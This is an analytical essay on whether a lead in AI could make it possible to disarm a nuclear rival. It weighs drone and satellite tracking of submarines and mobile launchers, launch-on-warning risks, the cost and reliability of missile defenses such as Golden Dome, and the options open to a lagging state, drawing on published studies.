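Better AI would help underwater drones follow submarines, but powering the drones may be harder than giving them good enough judgment. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved hydrogen and oxygen power system. The drone could travel 560 kilometers at 19 kilometers an hour, or about 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 kilometers an hour. At the slower speed it could pursue a submarine for about 12 days, while a missile submarine can stay at sea for months. Diesel engines would give a drone more range but are noisy. A small nuclear reactor would solve the endurance problem but make the drone cost nearly as much as a submarine.

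Drones could instead follow a submarine in relays. Because nobody knows where it will go, a fresh drone would have to be waiting wherever the last one ran low on power. Stefanick assumes that one drone can signal another from 10 kilometers away. Covering 10 million square kilometers would then take about 100,000 drones, plus many more to replace those in transit or under repair.

If AI made drones ten times cheaper, a fleet of that size might become affordable. But a signal loud enough to carry 10 kilometers would probably also alert the submarine. If the drones could communicate secretly over only 5 kilometers, the attacker would need 400,000 drones. The risk of the submarine hearing the signals is a better objection to Pimpale's plan than the price, because cheap manufacturing doesn't remove it.

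Drones are more useful to a country defending its own waters, where they travel short distances, can recharge at seabed stations and don't have to be quiet. They also need less judgment, because they can patrol a fixed route that their operators know well.

### Will the oceans become transparent?

Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better sensors were making nuclear forces much easier to find. *AI and ISR*, an essay on AI and military intelligence, describes them as arguing that remote sensing is undergoing a revolution, driven partly by constant satellite surveillance and underwater sensor networks. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues go further and warn that the difficulty of hiding missile submarines from new detection technologies may become "insuperable".

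Stefanick accepts that sensors are improving but disagrees that attackers will benefit most. A country can install a new sensor in its own waters, connect it by cable, and train its software on years of local recordings. An attacker has to make the same sensor work secretly, far from home, in water it knows less well. AI that produces convincing fake sounds would also help submarines hide, though Stefanick expects it only to improve on existing decoys.

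Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced sonar, and also concluded that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Stefanick and Sanchez make the stronger case about American submarines. Their argument rests on the size of the ocean, the weakness of the signals and the number of false alarms, and AI substantially changes only the last. The argument is less convincing for China, whose submarines are noisier and often in port. Forecasts for "the coming decades" also assume that science advances at roughly its usual pace, which people who expect a large AI lead dispute. But even very fast progress would have to produce a sensor that works over millions of square kilometers, and the attacker would have to deploy it widely without the rival noticing.

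### Watching launchers from space

Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines, at least when they are in the open. Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran say these conditions occur together over land about 30 percent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud. It can make detailed images of the ground or detect moving objects by the frequency shift their motion causes in the reflected signal. The Pentagon calls the second method "ground moving target indication".

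Tracking a mobile launcher depends on how long the satellites leave it unwatched. A launcher traveling at 40 kilometers an hour could be up to 7 kilometers away after ten minutes and 40 kilometers after an hour. It can only use roads and firm ground, so the search area is smaller than these distances suggest, but the area still grows quickly.

In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office studied the cost of a network of radar satellites. Fetter and Sankaran report that its best option had 21 satellites and would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to build. Even under the most optimistic assumptions, that network could have watched fairly fast-moving targets only 40 to 67 percent of the time. Making images with one-meter detail 75 percent of the time would have taken 88 satellites, which was far too expensive at about $1 billion for each extra satellite.

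Radar satellites have become much cheaper since the 2007 study. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, but each one can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as the satellites in that study. Replacing 88 of the study's satellites would take about 8,800 of ICEYE's, at a cost of $44 billion to $88 billion. The comparison is rough, since surveying a lot of ground isn't the same as watching one country constantly, but it suggests that small satellites have so far reduced the cost per satellite much more than the cost of surveillance.

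Mass production could make radar satellites much cheaper. SpaceX makes its Starlink satellites for about $250,000 each. If the cost of radar satellites fell tenfold, as Pimpale forecasts for military hardware in general, the network would cost $4 billion to $9 billion, excluding launch, which the United States or China could easily afford.

### The American tracking satellites

The United States is already building such a network, but its capabilities are mostly secret. In August 2025 a Space Force official said that the first satellites built to track moving ground targets would launch within a year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the service then corrected the date to 2028, saying that the earlier satellites could support the mission but were mainly for other purposes.

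That support now seems substantial. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, has launched hundreds of small satellites since 2024. The agency says they now help track moving targets, according to *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission* (Machi, 2026). Defense Daily's *More Satellites Allowing NRO To Transition From Demonstrations To Operations* reports that the NRO's director has also said the agency is ready to move from demonstrations to regular operations. The program is therefore closer than the 2028 date suggests.

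The Space Force won't say how many tracking satellites it plans, so outsiders can't calculate how often the satellites would observe a given road. GovExec (2025) reports that a squadron in the Indo-Pacific would be the first to use the system. It would be useful there for tracking tanks or anti-ship missiles in a conventional war, and deploying it doesn't show that the United States plans to disarm China. But Chinese planners have to consider whether it could also track their mobile nuclear launchers.

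### How launchers can hide

Satellites can lose track of a mobile launcher even in a region they watch constantly. Radar that detects motion loses the launcher when it stops, and imaging radar then has to recognize it among everything else that is standing still. A tunnel hides it from both. If a launcher enters a tunnel with nine similar trucks and they all leave by different roads, the satellites have ten vehicles to follow. If each of the ten then enters another tunnel with nine more trucks, there are a hundred to follow.

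MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that most research exaggerates the danger to mobile missiles by assuming that their crews operate them badly. He finds that simple changes in how crews operate could make the missiles survivable today, and that technical countermeasures, some already in use, could keep them safe for some time as sensors improve.

Terrain also helps conceal launchers. Russia's would hide under thick forest in wartime, according to Forecast International's *Discretion Assured* (2022). Countries can also disguise their launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile small enough to fit in a vehicle that looked exactly like a common semi-truck. Fetter and Sankaran say that even with the best satellite images, no one could have distinguished the vehicle from the hundreds of thousands of real trucks on Soviet roads. Today's large Chinese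 and Russian launchers can't pass for ordinary trucks, so their crews have to rely on cover and decoys unless their governments develop smaller missiles.

AI would help the attacker compare images from many satellites and notice patterns in where launchers go. The defender can respond by moving its launchers less predictably. It can also use AI to generate false radio traffic, and Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one would be fairly cheap.

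None of this guarantees that every launcher would survive. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, a study of China's DF-31 missiles, Li (2007) concluded that they were not certain to survive because the United States had so many warheads. But he also doubted that a proposed American radar network could track them if China used relatively simple countermeasures. Neither country could be fully confident of the outcome, and that still seems true, although both the satellites and the launchers are now much better.

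Launchers that stay in their garrisons get none of this protection. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites that can't follow dispersed launchers might still detect crews preparing to leave, which could tempt a country that expected war to strike before the launchers got away. A government might then delay dispersing its launchers to avoid provoking an attack, leaving them exposed for longer.

FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reports that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing spending on finding mobile missiles, and warns that countries may build more nuclear weapons in response.

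### Silos and launch on warning

AI would add little to an attack on silos, because their locations are known and warheads are already accurate enough to destroy most of them. A country can reinforce its silos with concrete, build more or leave some empty, but to keep most of its silo-based missiles from being destroyed in a large attack, it has to launch them before the attacking warheads arrive.

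All three major nuclear powers leave some doubt about whether they would.

- **The United States** said in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it keeps the ability to launch during an attack but doesn't rely on it, because its forces can survive a first blow. Its submarines make this claim believable.
- **Russia** has a published policy that permits a launch on warning without promising one. It keeps about half of its deployed warheads on land-based missiles, so it would lose more than the United States by waiting.
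- **China** has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and hasn't publicly adopted launch on warning. It could argue that firing after detecting an attack would keep the promise, since the other side would have launched first. But China can't fire missiles quickly while it stores their warheads elsewhere.

The defender benefits from some ambiguity about whether it would launch its silo-based missiles before an attacker's warheads arrive. Even if it has never said it would, the attacker can't assume that the silos will still be full by then.

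The defender has very little time to respond. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale notes that weapons launched from much closer could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, and estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the situation and order a response. If he is right, launch on warning would often fail against a surprise attack. In a crisis, leaders might already be waiting for news and could decide faster, though an attacker couldn't be sure how fast.

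Less warning time also makes a mistake more likely. In 1979 a training exercise made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight on clouds as American missiles. Both times, people had a few minutes to doubt the warning and compare it with other evidence.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has one serious false alarm a year, and that its officers might fail to recognize the mistake one time in a thousand if they have 20 minutes to check, but one time in a hundred if they have 8. Cutting the time from 20 minutes to 8 would then raise the chance of at least one such failure over 20 years from 2 percent to 18 percent. An attacker's progress against submarines and mobile launchers would add to the danger by making the rival depend more on a quick launch.

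Better sensors can reduce this risk. Fetter and Sankaran suggest adding heat sensors to large networks of small satellites, which would be much harder to disable than the few warning satellites that countries use now. Having several independent sensors would also make false alarms easier to recognize, but it would give leaders hardly any more time to decide how to respond.

### What would change the assessment

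The main obstacle to disarming the United States would be its submarines at sea. For China, it would be mobile launchers that had scattered, though a surprise attack in peacetime would catch most of them in their garrisons. Russia would probably be harder to disarm than China, because an attacker would have to find quieter submarines in defended waters and launchers in very large forests, and destroy missiles that are already armed and ready.

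The United States could test the claim about submarines by giving a team the best available AI and sensors and asking it to track every American missile submarine at sea for a year, while the crews did everything they could to escape. If the team kept contact with all of them for weeks at a time, Stefanick and Sanchez would be wrong about the most important case. Finding each submarine once or twice would be much weaker evidence against them. The navy would keep the result secret, so outsiders would have to look for deployments they might be able to see, such as tens of thousands of long-range drones or a dense network of sensors across the open ocean.

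A similar trial for mobile launchers would be much cheaper. The Space Force could try to follow a few dozen trucks for a month through forests, tunnels and heavy traffic, leaving the drivers free to use decoys and change their routes. Success against drivers who followed the same roads every day would be weak evidence that the Space Force could track launchers in a crisis.

China could also make either kind of tracking less useful. Regularly patrolling the open Pacific with quieter submarines would give it some protection even against a surprise attack, as would keeping some armed launchers away from their garrisons in peacetime.

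## Could missile defense stop what survives?

A submarine that survived a first strike could fire all its missiles within about 15 minutes, and the attacker would have to shoot them down. Under Pimpale's plan, the defense would only need to stop a few dozen surviving warheads rather than an intact arsenal.

Even a few surviving submarines and mobile launchers could fire many warheads. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* estimates that one Russian submarine carries 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. A Chinese submarine carries 12 missiles, and a mobile launcher carries one, usually with several warheads. No country today could stop a submarine's full load. An AI lead might make interceptors cheap enough to buy in huge numbers, but they would also have to distinguish real warheads from decoys.

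### Three chances to hit a missile

A defense can try to hit a long-range missile in any of its three phases of flight. The times in the table come mainly from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could defend itself against North Korea.

| Phase | How long it lasts | What helps the defense | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
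| Boost, while the engines burn | 3 to 5 minutes, less for some solid-fuel missiles | The exhaust is bright, and the warheads are still on board | Interceptors must already be close |
| Midcourse, coasting through space | 20 to 30 minutes | There is time for several shots, and one site can protect a large area | Decoys look like warheads |
| Terminal, back in the atmosphere | Less than a minute | Air slows light decoys | Each battery protects only a small area |

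The boost phase is the most attractive time to intercept a missile, because one hit keeps all of its warheads from reaching their targets. But the interceptor has only a few minutes to reach the missile, which may launch from deep inside the rival's territory or from a distant ocean. A warhead can also survive the hit and fall short of its target, perhaps onto a third country.

Once the engines stop, the missile releases its warheads, so one target becomes several, and it can release decoys too. In air, a light balloon would quickly fall behind a heavy warhead, but in space both follow the same path. A balloon with an aluminum coating can look like a warhead to radar and infrared sensors. The rival can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so the defense has to pick the right balloon out of many. The American Physical Society considers this problem unsolved.

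Defenders can tell light decoys from warheads once both enter the atmosphere, but by then the warheads are seconds from their targets. In the 1960s the United States developed an interceptor called Sprint, which reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds. Its range was so short that a large city might have needed several batteries.

Most plans combine defenses that work in different phases of a missile's flight. If a boost-phase defense stopped 90 percent of a Russian submarine's missiles, one or two would get through on average, and the midcourse defense would have to stop about ten warheads instead of 100.

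### What 44 interceptors could do

The United States has one system designed to protect the whole country from long-range missiles, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a kill vehicle that steers into the path of a warhead and destroys it by collision. The system has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999.

Because one shot often misses, the military would fire four or five interceptors at each object. If each shot has a 45 percent chance of missing and the shots are independent, the chance that at least one of four hits is 1 − 0.45⁴, or 96 percent. Pimpale thinks President Trump's 2017 claim of 97 percent came from a calculation like this. But at four shots each, 44 interceptors can cover only 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is 0.959¹¹, or about 63 percent.

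Firing four interceptors at each warhead, the US system can cover 11 warheads, and a Russian submarine carries about nine times as many. If the United States instead fired one interceptor at each of 44 warheads, it would stop about 24 on average, and about 76 would get through. Even a Chinese submarine with a single warhead on each of its 12 missiles would slightly exceed the 11 that the system can cover.

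The 63 percent is also very uncertain. Twenty tests are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent, which would put the chance of stopping all 11 warheads between 7 and 97 percent. The tests were easy, too. According to the American Physical Society, the military scripted them, and only two used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile. Every successful test was timed so that the kill vehicle had a sunlit target against a dark background. When the tests included decoys, engineers made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. The system has never faced several missiles at once.

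If the interceptors share a design flaw, or can't recognize the warhead, all four fired at it may miss. A 10 percent chance of such a flaw would cap the chance of success at 90 percent, however many interceptors the country bought. At four interceptors per target, a single warhead with ten convincing decoys would use up all 44.

The Navy's SM-3 Block IIA interceptors could add hundreds of shots. One hit an intercontinental-range target in November 2020 under very favorable conditions, but the Navy designed them for shorter-range missiles, and they have the same weakness against decoys.

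Pimpale expects each of his $3 million ground-based interceptors to carry tens of small kill vehicles. He thinks such a defense could very likely stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. If each shot still had a 55 percent chance of success, the defense would need about ten shots at each of the 320 warheads, or 3,200 kill vehicles, for a 90 percent chance of stopping them all. With 20 kill vehicles on each interceptor, that would take 160 interceptors, costing about $500 million plus silos. Ten convincing decoys for each warhead would raise this to 1,760 interceptors and about $5 billion. At these prices, a rich country could counter many decoys by shooting at everything.

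The prices are hard to believe, though. The Pentagon expects its Next Generation Interceptor, due to enter service around 2028, to cost $18 billion over its lifetime for 31 interceptors, or more than half a billion dollars each. Much of that is for development, which AI might make cheaper, but $3 million is less than 1 percent of the cost per interceptor.

A way to identify decoys would help more than cheaper rockets. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse that vaporizes a little of its surface. The recoil would push a light decoy slightly off course but hardly move a warhead. This takes much less power than destroying a missile, which the American Physical Society doesn't expect lasers to be able to do within 15 years. The Pentagon has studied using drone-mounted lasers to track and identify objects in space, but requested no money for the program in its 2022 budget. AI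 could help design the lasers and interpret the sensor data, so a lead in AI might be especially useful here.

### Why interceptors in orbit come in thousands

Interceptors in orbit could attack missiles during the boost phase, before they release any decoys. In 1987 American researchers proposed Brilliant Pebbles, a network of about 10,000 such interceptors, each with its own sensors. The program shrank in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration ended it in 1993. Golden Dome, the missile defense program Trump announced in January 2025, revives the idea.

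A space-based interceptor must orbit no more than a few hundred kilometers up to reach a missile in time, and at that height it can't stay over one place. The American Physical Society estimates that an interceptor with a top speed of 4 kilometers a second could reach a slow-burning North Korean missile from about 1,000 kilometers away. A circle of that radius covers less than 1 percent of the area the interceptors pass over, so at any moment more than 99 percent of them would be too far away to reach the missile.

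If the interceptors are evenly spread, the number needed to have one within reach on average is roughly

N = 4z(R/d)²

where R is the Earth's radius, d is how far an interceptor can reach, and z is the share of the Earth's surface beneath the orbits. Halving the reach quadruples the number. A real network has to be several times larger than N, because it can't have gaps.

The American Physical Society's estimate that stopping one North Korean missile would take 1,600 interceptors is for the solid-fueled Hwasong-18. Stopping the liquid-fueled Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, would take a network of at least 400. After satellites detect and track the Hwasong-15, an interceptor has about 220 seconds to reach it. The Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds, which leaves 120. An interceptor can travel about half as far in that time, so the network needs four times as many.

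That figure assumes that the interceptors fire automatically. Allowing 30 seconds for a person to decide whether to fire raises it to 3,600. Neither network would defend Alaska or the northernmost cities of the other states. The figure is easy to misquote because the study also gives 1,600 as the number for four Hwasong-15s launched together.

Several missiles fired together from one place are much harder to stop, because each interceptor works only once and only the few overhead can reach them. Stopping ten Hwasong-18s would take 16,000 interceptors, or 36,000 if the defender is to have time to decide whether to fire. A submarine is the worst case for the defender because it launches all its missiles from almost the same point.

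The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has also designed a network, which would use 7,800 interceptors to take two shots at each of ten missiles, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Pimpale assumes 10,000 interceptors for each missile, so his total of 100,000 would cover ten missiles fired together. Stopping 20 fired together from one submarine would take 200,000. The table applies each ratio to a Russian submarine.

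| Estimate | Interceptors per missile | For 16 missiles fired together |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, two shots at each | 780 | About 12,500 |
| American Physical Society, solid fuel, automatic firing | 1,600 | 25,600 |
| American Physical Society, solid fuel, 30 seconds to decide | 3,600 | 57,600 |
| Pimpale | 10,000 | 160,000 |

CBO's ratio is low partly because CBO seems to assume a very fast reaction. Stein, Lewis and Lair infer in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) that CBO allows only about 15 seconds between the missile's launch and the interceptor's. They point out that this would leave almost no time for anyone to decide whether to intercept, and that the system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

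The submarine might not fire all its missiles at once. Pimpale puts the rate at about one missile a minute, and the American Physical Society estimates that fresh interceptors would move into place within about 200 seconds. Each set of interceptors would then face only three or four missiles, which would cut the numbers in the table by about three-quarters. A country that had just launched a first strike could also let its interceptors fire automatically, because it would expect any missile to be retaliation.

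But interceptors also miss. If each shot has a 55 percent chance of hitting, a 90 percent chance of stopping all 16 missiles would take seven shots at each. Given all this, 100,000 interceptors seems a reasonable guess for stopping one submarine's missiles. That might not be enough against two submarines firing from the same area. Pimpale accepts that a rival could group its submarines for this reason, though they would be easier to find.

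He is too optimistic about mobile launchers, which worry him less because each carries only one missile. Several launchers within a few hundred kilometers of each other could fire at about the same time and use up many of the same interceptors. But their crews would have to coordinate after an attack that had probably damaged their communications.

### A hundred thousand interceptors for $20 billion

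Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion. He assumes each weighs about a ton and costs $100,000 to build and another $100,000 to launch, at $100 per kilogram.

Nobody can buy a launch at that price yet. Pimpale expects SpaceX's Starship, which is designed to be fully reusable, to make it possible. He puts the current price on SpaceX's Falcon 9 at $1,600 per kilogram, which would bring the cost of launch alone to $160 billion. Stein and colleagues calculate that customers now pay about $4,200 per kilogram for a dedicated Falcon 9, although SpaceX's own cost may be as low as $857 per kilogram.

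The cost of building each interceptor matters even more. In 1988 congressional auditors estimated that producing several thousand Brilliant Pebbles would cost $1.6 billion, which Pimpale converts to between $0.88 million and $1.47 million each in today's money. He expects mass production and AI to cut this about tenfold. The 1988 estimate is a weak starting point because nobody had built a working interceptor. Most plans were based on a speed of 6 kilometers a second, but 1987 technology would have achieved about 1.

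| Assumed price | First 100,000 interceptors | Replacements, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to build, $100 per kilogram to launch | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| $100,000 to build, $1,600 per kilogram to launch | $170 billion | $34 billion |
| $3 million per ton to build and launch, as for Starlink | $300 billion | $60 billion |
| $22 million each, CBO's average | $2.2 trillion | $440 billion |

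The last column is needed because thin air at this height slowly drags satellites down. They last about five years, so the country would have to replace 20,000 a year. At 100 tons per rocket, that is about 200 launches every year for as long as it wanted the defense. A leader could avoid most of this expense if it planned a single surprise attack, but not if it wanted to threaten its rival for decades.

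Launch prices have little effect on CBO's estimate, because launch makes up less than 5 percent of the cost of its interceptors at the assumed price of $500 per kilogram. In an earlier letter reported by Breaking Defense (2025), CBO found that the fall in launch prices had lowered its older estimates for space-based defenses by 30 to 40 percent, a much smaller reduction than Pimpale's argument requires.

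Starlink is probably the fairest optimistic comparison, because SpaceX achieved its low costs without advanced AI. An interceptor is more demanding to build than an internet satellite, and the American Physical Society knows of no Pentagon program that has achieved such savings for a whole system. But the Society assumes that an interceptor and its housing would weigh only about 600 kilograms, which would reduce the Starlink-based cost estimate from $300 billion to $180 billion.

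Pimpale's estimate is probably much too low, but he might still be right that a superpower could afford the network, because even $300 billion spread over five years would take only about 7 percent of the American defense budget. He would be wrong if prices were anywhere near CBO's.

### Golden Dome so far

The Pentagon expects Golden Dome to cost about $185 billion over its first ten years. CBO estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would meet the goals in Trump's order. Space-based interceptors account for $743 billion of that, and without them the total would fall to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). These interceptors could handle only ten missiles at a time. CBO says Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have.

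General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, disputes the price, arguing that CBO extrapolated from older weapons programs and ignored commercial ways of building satellites, according to ISS Tracker's *Golden Dome chief pushes back on $1.2 trillion CBO estimate*. He may be right that new companies can do much better on cost. But the Pentagon hasn't published how many interceptors it plans or what each should cost, so outsiders can't check. Guetlein has also told Congress that he won't produce boost-phase interceptors unless they are affordable.

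The Space Force has committed up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies for prototypes and wants a test in orbit by 2028. In August, Mullick (2026) reported in *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* that SpaceX and Northrop Grumman had finished important ground tests. The Pentagon has since dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the contest to develop interceptor control software because they did poorly in the first stage, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, which cites Bloomberg. It also dropped two companies working on how to launch interceptors from a spacecraft. SpaceX still has other Golden Dome work, and a contest is supposed to eliminate weaker designs. Pimpale expects cheap interceptors mainly because of AI and relies on SpaceX mostly for cheap launches. This contest didn't test launch costs,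 so its outcome gives little reason to revise his estimate.

China is working on the same technology. In late October 2026, a Chinese satellite about the size of an SUV fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to The Korea Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It is the first publicly known attempt of its kind, and it is unclear whether the projectile hit. The test suggests that the United States is not far ahead in this field, if it is ahead at all, though one test is little evidence about a network of thousands.

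### Could AI reverse the cost-exchange ratio?

A rival would respond by building more missiles, so the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of stopping one more missile with the cost of building it, matters as well as the total price. Pimpale illustrates how AI could reverse the ratio in the defender's favor with a $100,000 interceptor that stops a $1 million missile. This example assumes one interceptor per missile, but in orbit the leader has to buy thousands of interceptors to have one more in the right place, because most are out of range at any given moment.

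The American Physical Society estimates that an extra missile would cost a rival about $20 million. The table shows what the leader would have to spend in response if the rival fired that missile together with others from the same place.

| Assumptions | Cost to the leader of one extra missile | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale: 10,000 interceptors at $200,000 each, with launch | $2 billion | 100 to 1 |
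| American Physical Society's 1,600 interceptors at Pimpale's price | $320 million | 16 to 1 |
| Congressional Budget Office: 780 interceptors at $22 million each | $17 billion | 860 to 1 |

Even by Pimpale's numbers, the ratio is 100 to 1 against the leader. The American Physical Society, using older prices, estimated about 1,000 to 1.

The leader's position is better if it has struck first, because the rival's extra missiles must then survive the strike. If the strike destroys 95 percent of them, the rival must buy 20 missiles to have one left, which turns a ratio of 100 to 1 into 5 to 1, and 16 to 1 into slightly less than 1 to 1. The same network can also intercept missiles launched from widely separated places, since they meet different interceptors. But the rival would put its new missiles where they were most likely to survive. If it could add four missiles to a submarine that the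 leader couldn't find, all four would survive the strike.

AI could more easily reverse the cost ratio for ground-based interceptors. If a $3 million rocket carried 20 kill vehicles, ten shots at a warhead would cost $1.5 million. A $20 million missile with four warheads costs $5 million per warhead, so the leader would spend 30 cents for each dollar its rival spent. If each warhead came with ten convincing decoys, the leader would have to shoot at those too and would spend $3.30. The outcome depends on whether AI is better at recognizing decoys or at designing them. Designing them looks easier, because the rival can keep its best decoys secret until it uses them.

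A rival could also build missiles that burn faster. Russia's solid-fuel Topol burns for about 186 seconds. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that a single-warhead missile could finish burning in 100 seconds if its designers accepted a smaller payload. If interceptors set off 45 seconds after the missile, the shorter burn would cut their flight time from 141 seconds to 55, and the leader would need more than six times as many interceptors.

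A wrong burn time has distorted this debate before. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that adding Brilliant Pebbles interceptors would cost less than adding the Soviet SS-18 missiles they could stop. They assumed the interceptors would have 600 seconds to reach each missile. Stein and colleagues estimate that the SS-18's engines burn for only 245 to 264 seconds, and that it would have released most of its warheads within another 100 seconds. With these times and a 45-second delay, the network would have to be roughly three to seven times larger.

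Some weapons would avoid such a defense entirely. Cruise missiles never enter space, and Russia is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon. Pimpale thinks these are minor threats, because a first strike would destroy most of the aircraft and submarines that carry them. Hypersonic gliders, which maneuver through the upper atmosphere, are more serious, but they launch on ordinary rockets, so interceptors in orbit could attack them during the boost phase. Gliders are also so heavy that Russia's Sarmat missile can carry only three of them, compared with 16 ordinary warheads.

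New boosters and gliders take years to develop, so a leader with much better AI might have some time before a rival could deploy them. The rival could add warheads and decoys sooner. AI probably couldn't reverse the ratio for interceptors in orbit unless the first strike had already destroyed nearly all of the rival's arsenal.

### The price and the tests that would make it credible

A network of 100,000 interceptors would be believable if each cost about $2 million, including launch. The network would cost $200 billion, or $40 billion a year over a five-year life, which is about 5 percent of US defense spending. CBO's price per interceptor is 11 times higher. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts for military hardware in general would be nearly enough, but his estimate for interceptors requires a more than hundredfold fall. The $2 million price would have to come from a contract for thousands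 of interceptors, because a company might sell a few prototypes at a loss.

Testing is the harder part. To be 95 percent confident that an interceptor hits its target at least 90 percent of the time, the Pentagon would need 29 hits in a row in tests. It has tested its present system less than once a year, at $200 million to $300 million a test. At the rate the Navy tests its Trident missiles, about five times a year, 29 interceptor tests would take almost six years. Cheap interceptors would allow more frequent tests, but the Pentagon would also need more test ranges and trained staff.

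The tests would have to resemble a real attack, with several missiles arriving at once, crews who don't know when to expect them, and decoys designed by a team outside the program. If the interceptors repeatedly picked out the real warheads under those conditions, that would be much better evidence for Pimpale's argument than a fall in price. But the rival could also watch many of these tests and use what it learned to design better decoys.

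## How a lagging nuclear state can respond

A country that fell behind in AI would probably have several years to protect its nuclear forces while the leader built satellites, drones and interceptors. It would have many options, but the cheapest and fastest also make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Pimpale considers four: enlarging the arsenal, acquiring last-resort deterrents, negotiating a treaty, and holding back the leader's AI. He thinks early measures would achieve far more than late ones, but that none would reliably protect a deterrent against a rival with an arbitrarily large lead.

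A country can also change how it deploys and controls the weapons it already has. The ratings in the table are rough.

| Response | Cost | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | High | Years | An arms race |
| More submarines at sea | Moderate with existing boats, very high with new ones | Months for longer patrols, at least five years for a new class | Weaker political control over armed weapons |
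| Armed launchers away from their garrisons | Low | Days to weeks | Accidents, and a rival that mistakes the move for preparation to attack |
| Higher alert | Low | Hours to days | A launch after a false alarm |
| Delegated or automated retaliation | Low to moderate | Months to years | A launch that no leader wanted |
| Last-resort deterrents | Varies | Probably years | Enormous harm to uninvolved countries |

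### More weapons, better protected

A larger arsenal helps the lagging state because more weapons survive a strike that destroys a fixed share of them. Suppose the leader's missile defense can stop ten warheads. If the leader's first strike destroys 95 percent of the lagging state's arsenal, that state must start with more than 200 warheads for any to get through. At 99 percent it needs more than 1,000, and at 99.9 percent more than 10,000. Building more weapons is therefore a good response to a fairly effective strike, but it becomes a very poor one when the strike is nearly perfect.

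Pimpale expects a build-up of warheads and missiles to work in the short term, because even a country with weak AI knows how to mass-produce them. He is more pessimistic about the long term. Past arms races often ended when both sides found them too expensive, but AI might cut the leader's costs so much that it could keep building after its rival had to stop. Those costs would have to fall a great deal, since even at Pimpale's own prices, expanding an interceptor network in orbit costs far more than building the missiles it would stop.

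Keeping more submarines at sea protects against a surprise attack, but it requires a large fleet. Britain and France each own four missile submarines to keep one on patrol at all times. At that ratio, China's six could keep one at sea, and sometimes two. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of destroying each boat, a second one would raise the chance that at least one survived from 10 to 19 percent. If quieter boats cut the attacker's chance to 50 percent, the chance that at least one of two survived would be 75 percent. China would gain more from making its submarines harder to find than from sending out another noisy one, but new submarines take years to build.

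Dispersing mobile launchers is a quicker solution. Suppose China kept 25 armed launchers away from their garrisons at all times. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each one would have only a 28 percent chance of destroying them all, if the attempts were independent. This would cost little, because China already has the launchers. But the Central Military Commission would have to give warheads to missile crews in peacetime, which it has avoided for decades, and the crews would have to drive them on public roads.

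### How China has responded so far

China, which is building up its nuclear arsenal, is the best current example of a state that seems to fear for its deterrent. It is on course to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. To get there, it would have to add about 100 warheads a year, five times as many as it added in 2025. A strike that destroyed 99 percent of China's warheads would leave 6 today but 15 out of 1,500, enough to get past a defense that could stop ten.

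It is hard to say how much of this build-up comes from fear. American missile defenses and accurate weapons gave China good reason to want a larger force, but a larger force also brings prestige and could discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. AI can't have been the main cause, because China started building the new silo fields several years before governments began to worry much about an AI lead.

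The build-up has also alarmed other countries. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the United States, China and Russia as modernizing their arsenals to close "perceived nuclear deterrence gaps". Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one country's steps to protect itself make its rivals feel less safe, so they take similar steps.

China's reaction to THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) shows how sensitive a government can be to a small threat. In 2016, the United States and South Korea agreed to deploy one THAAD battery in South Korea to stop North Korean missiles near the end of their flight. Its few dozen interceptors could not have hit Chinese missiles on their way to the United States, so China objected mainly to the radar. Besides guiding THAAD's own interceptors, the radar has a second mode that can observe missiles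 much farther away. Chinese experts feared that it would track Chinese missiles as they released their warheads and decoys, helping other American defenses tell the warheads from the decoys.

The United States already had two radars of this type in Japan, so a third probably made little difference to China's ability to retaliate. China still punished South Korea severely. It stopped group tours to the country, and the number of Chinese visitors fell by about half in 2017. It also forced Lotte, which had provided land for the battery, to close most of its supermarkets in China. South Korea kept the first battery, but the dispute eased that October after the government said it had no plans to accept more THAAD batteries, join an American missile defense network or form a military alliance with the United States and Japan.

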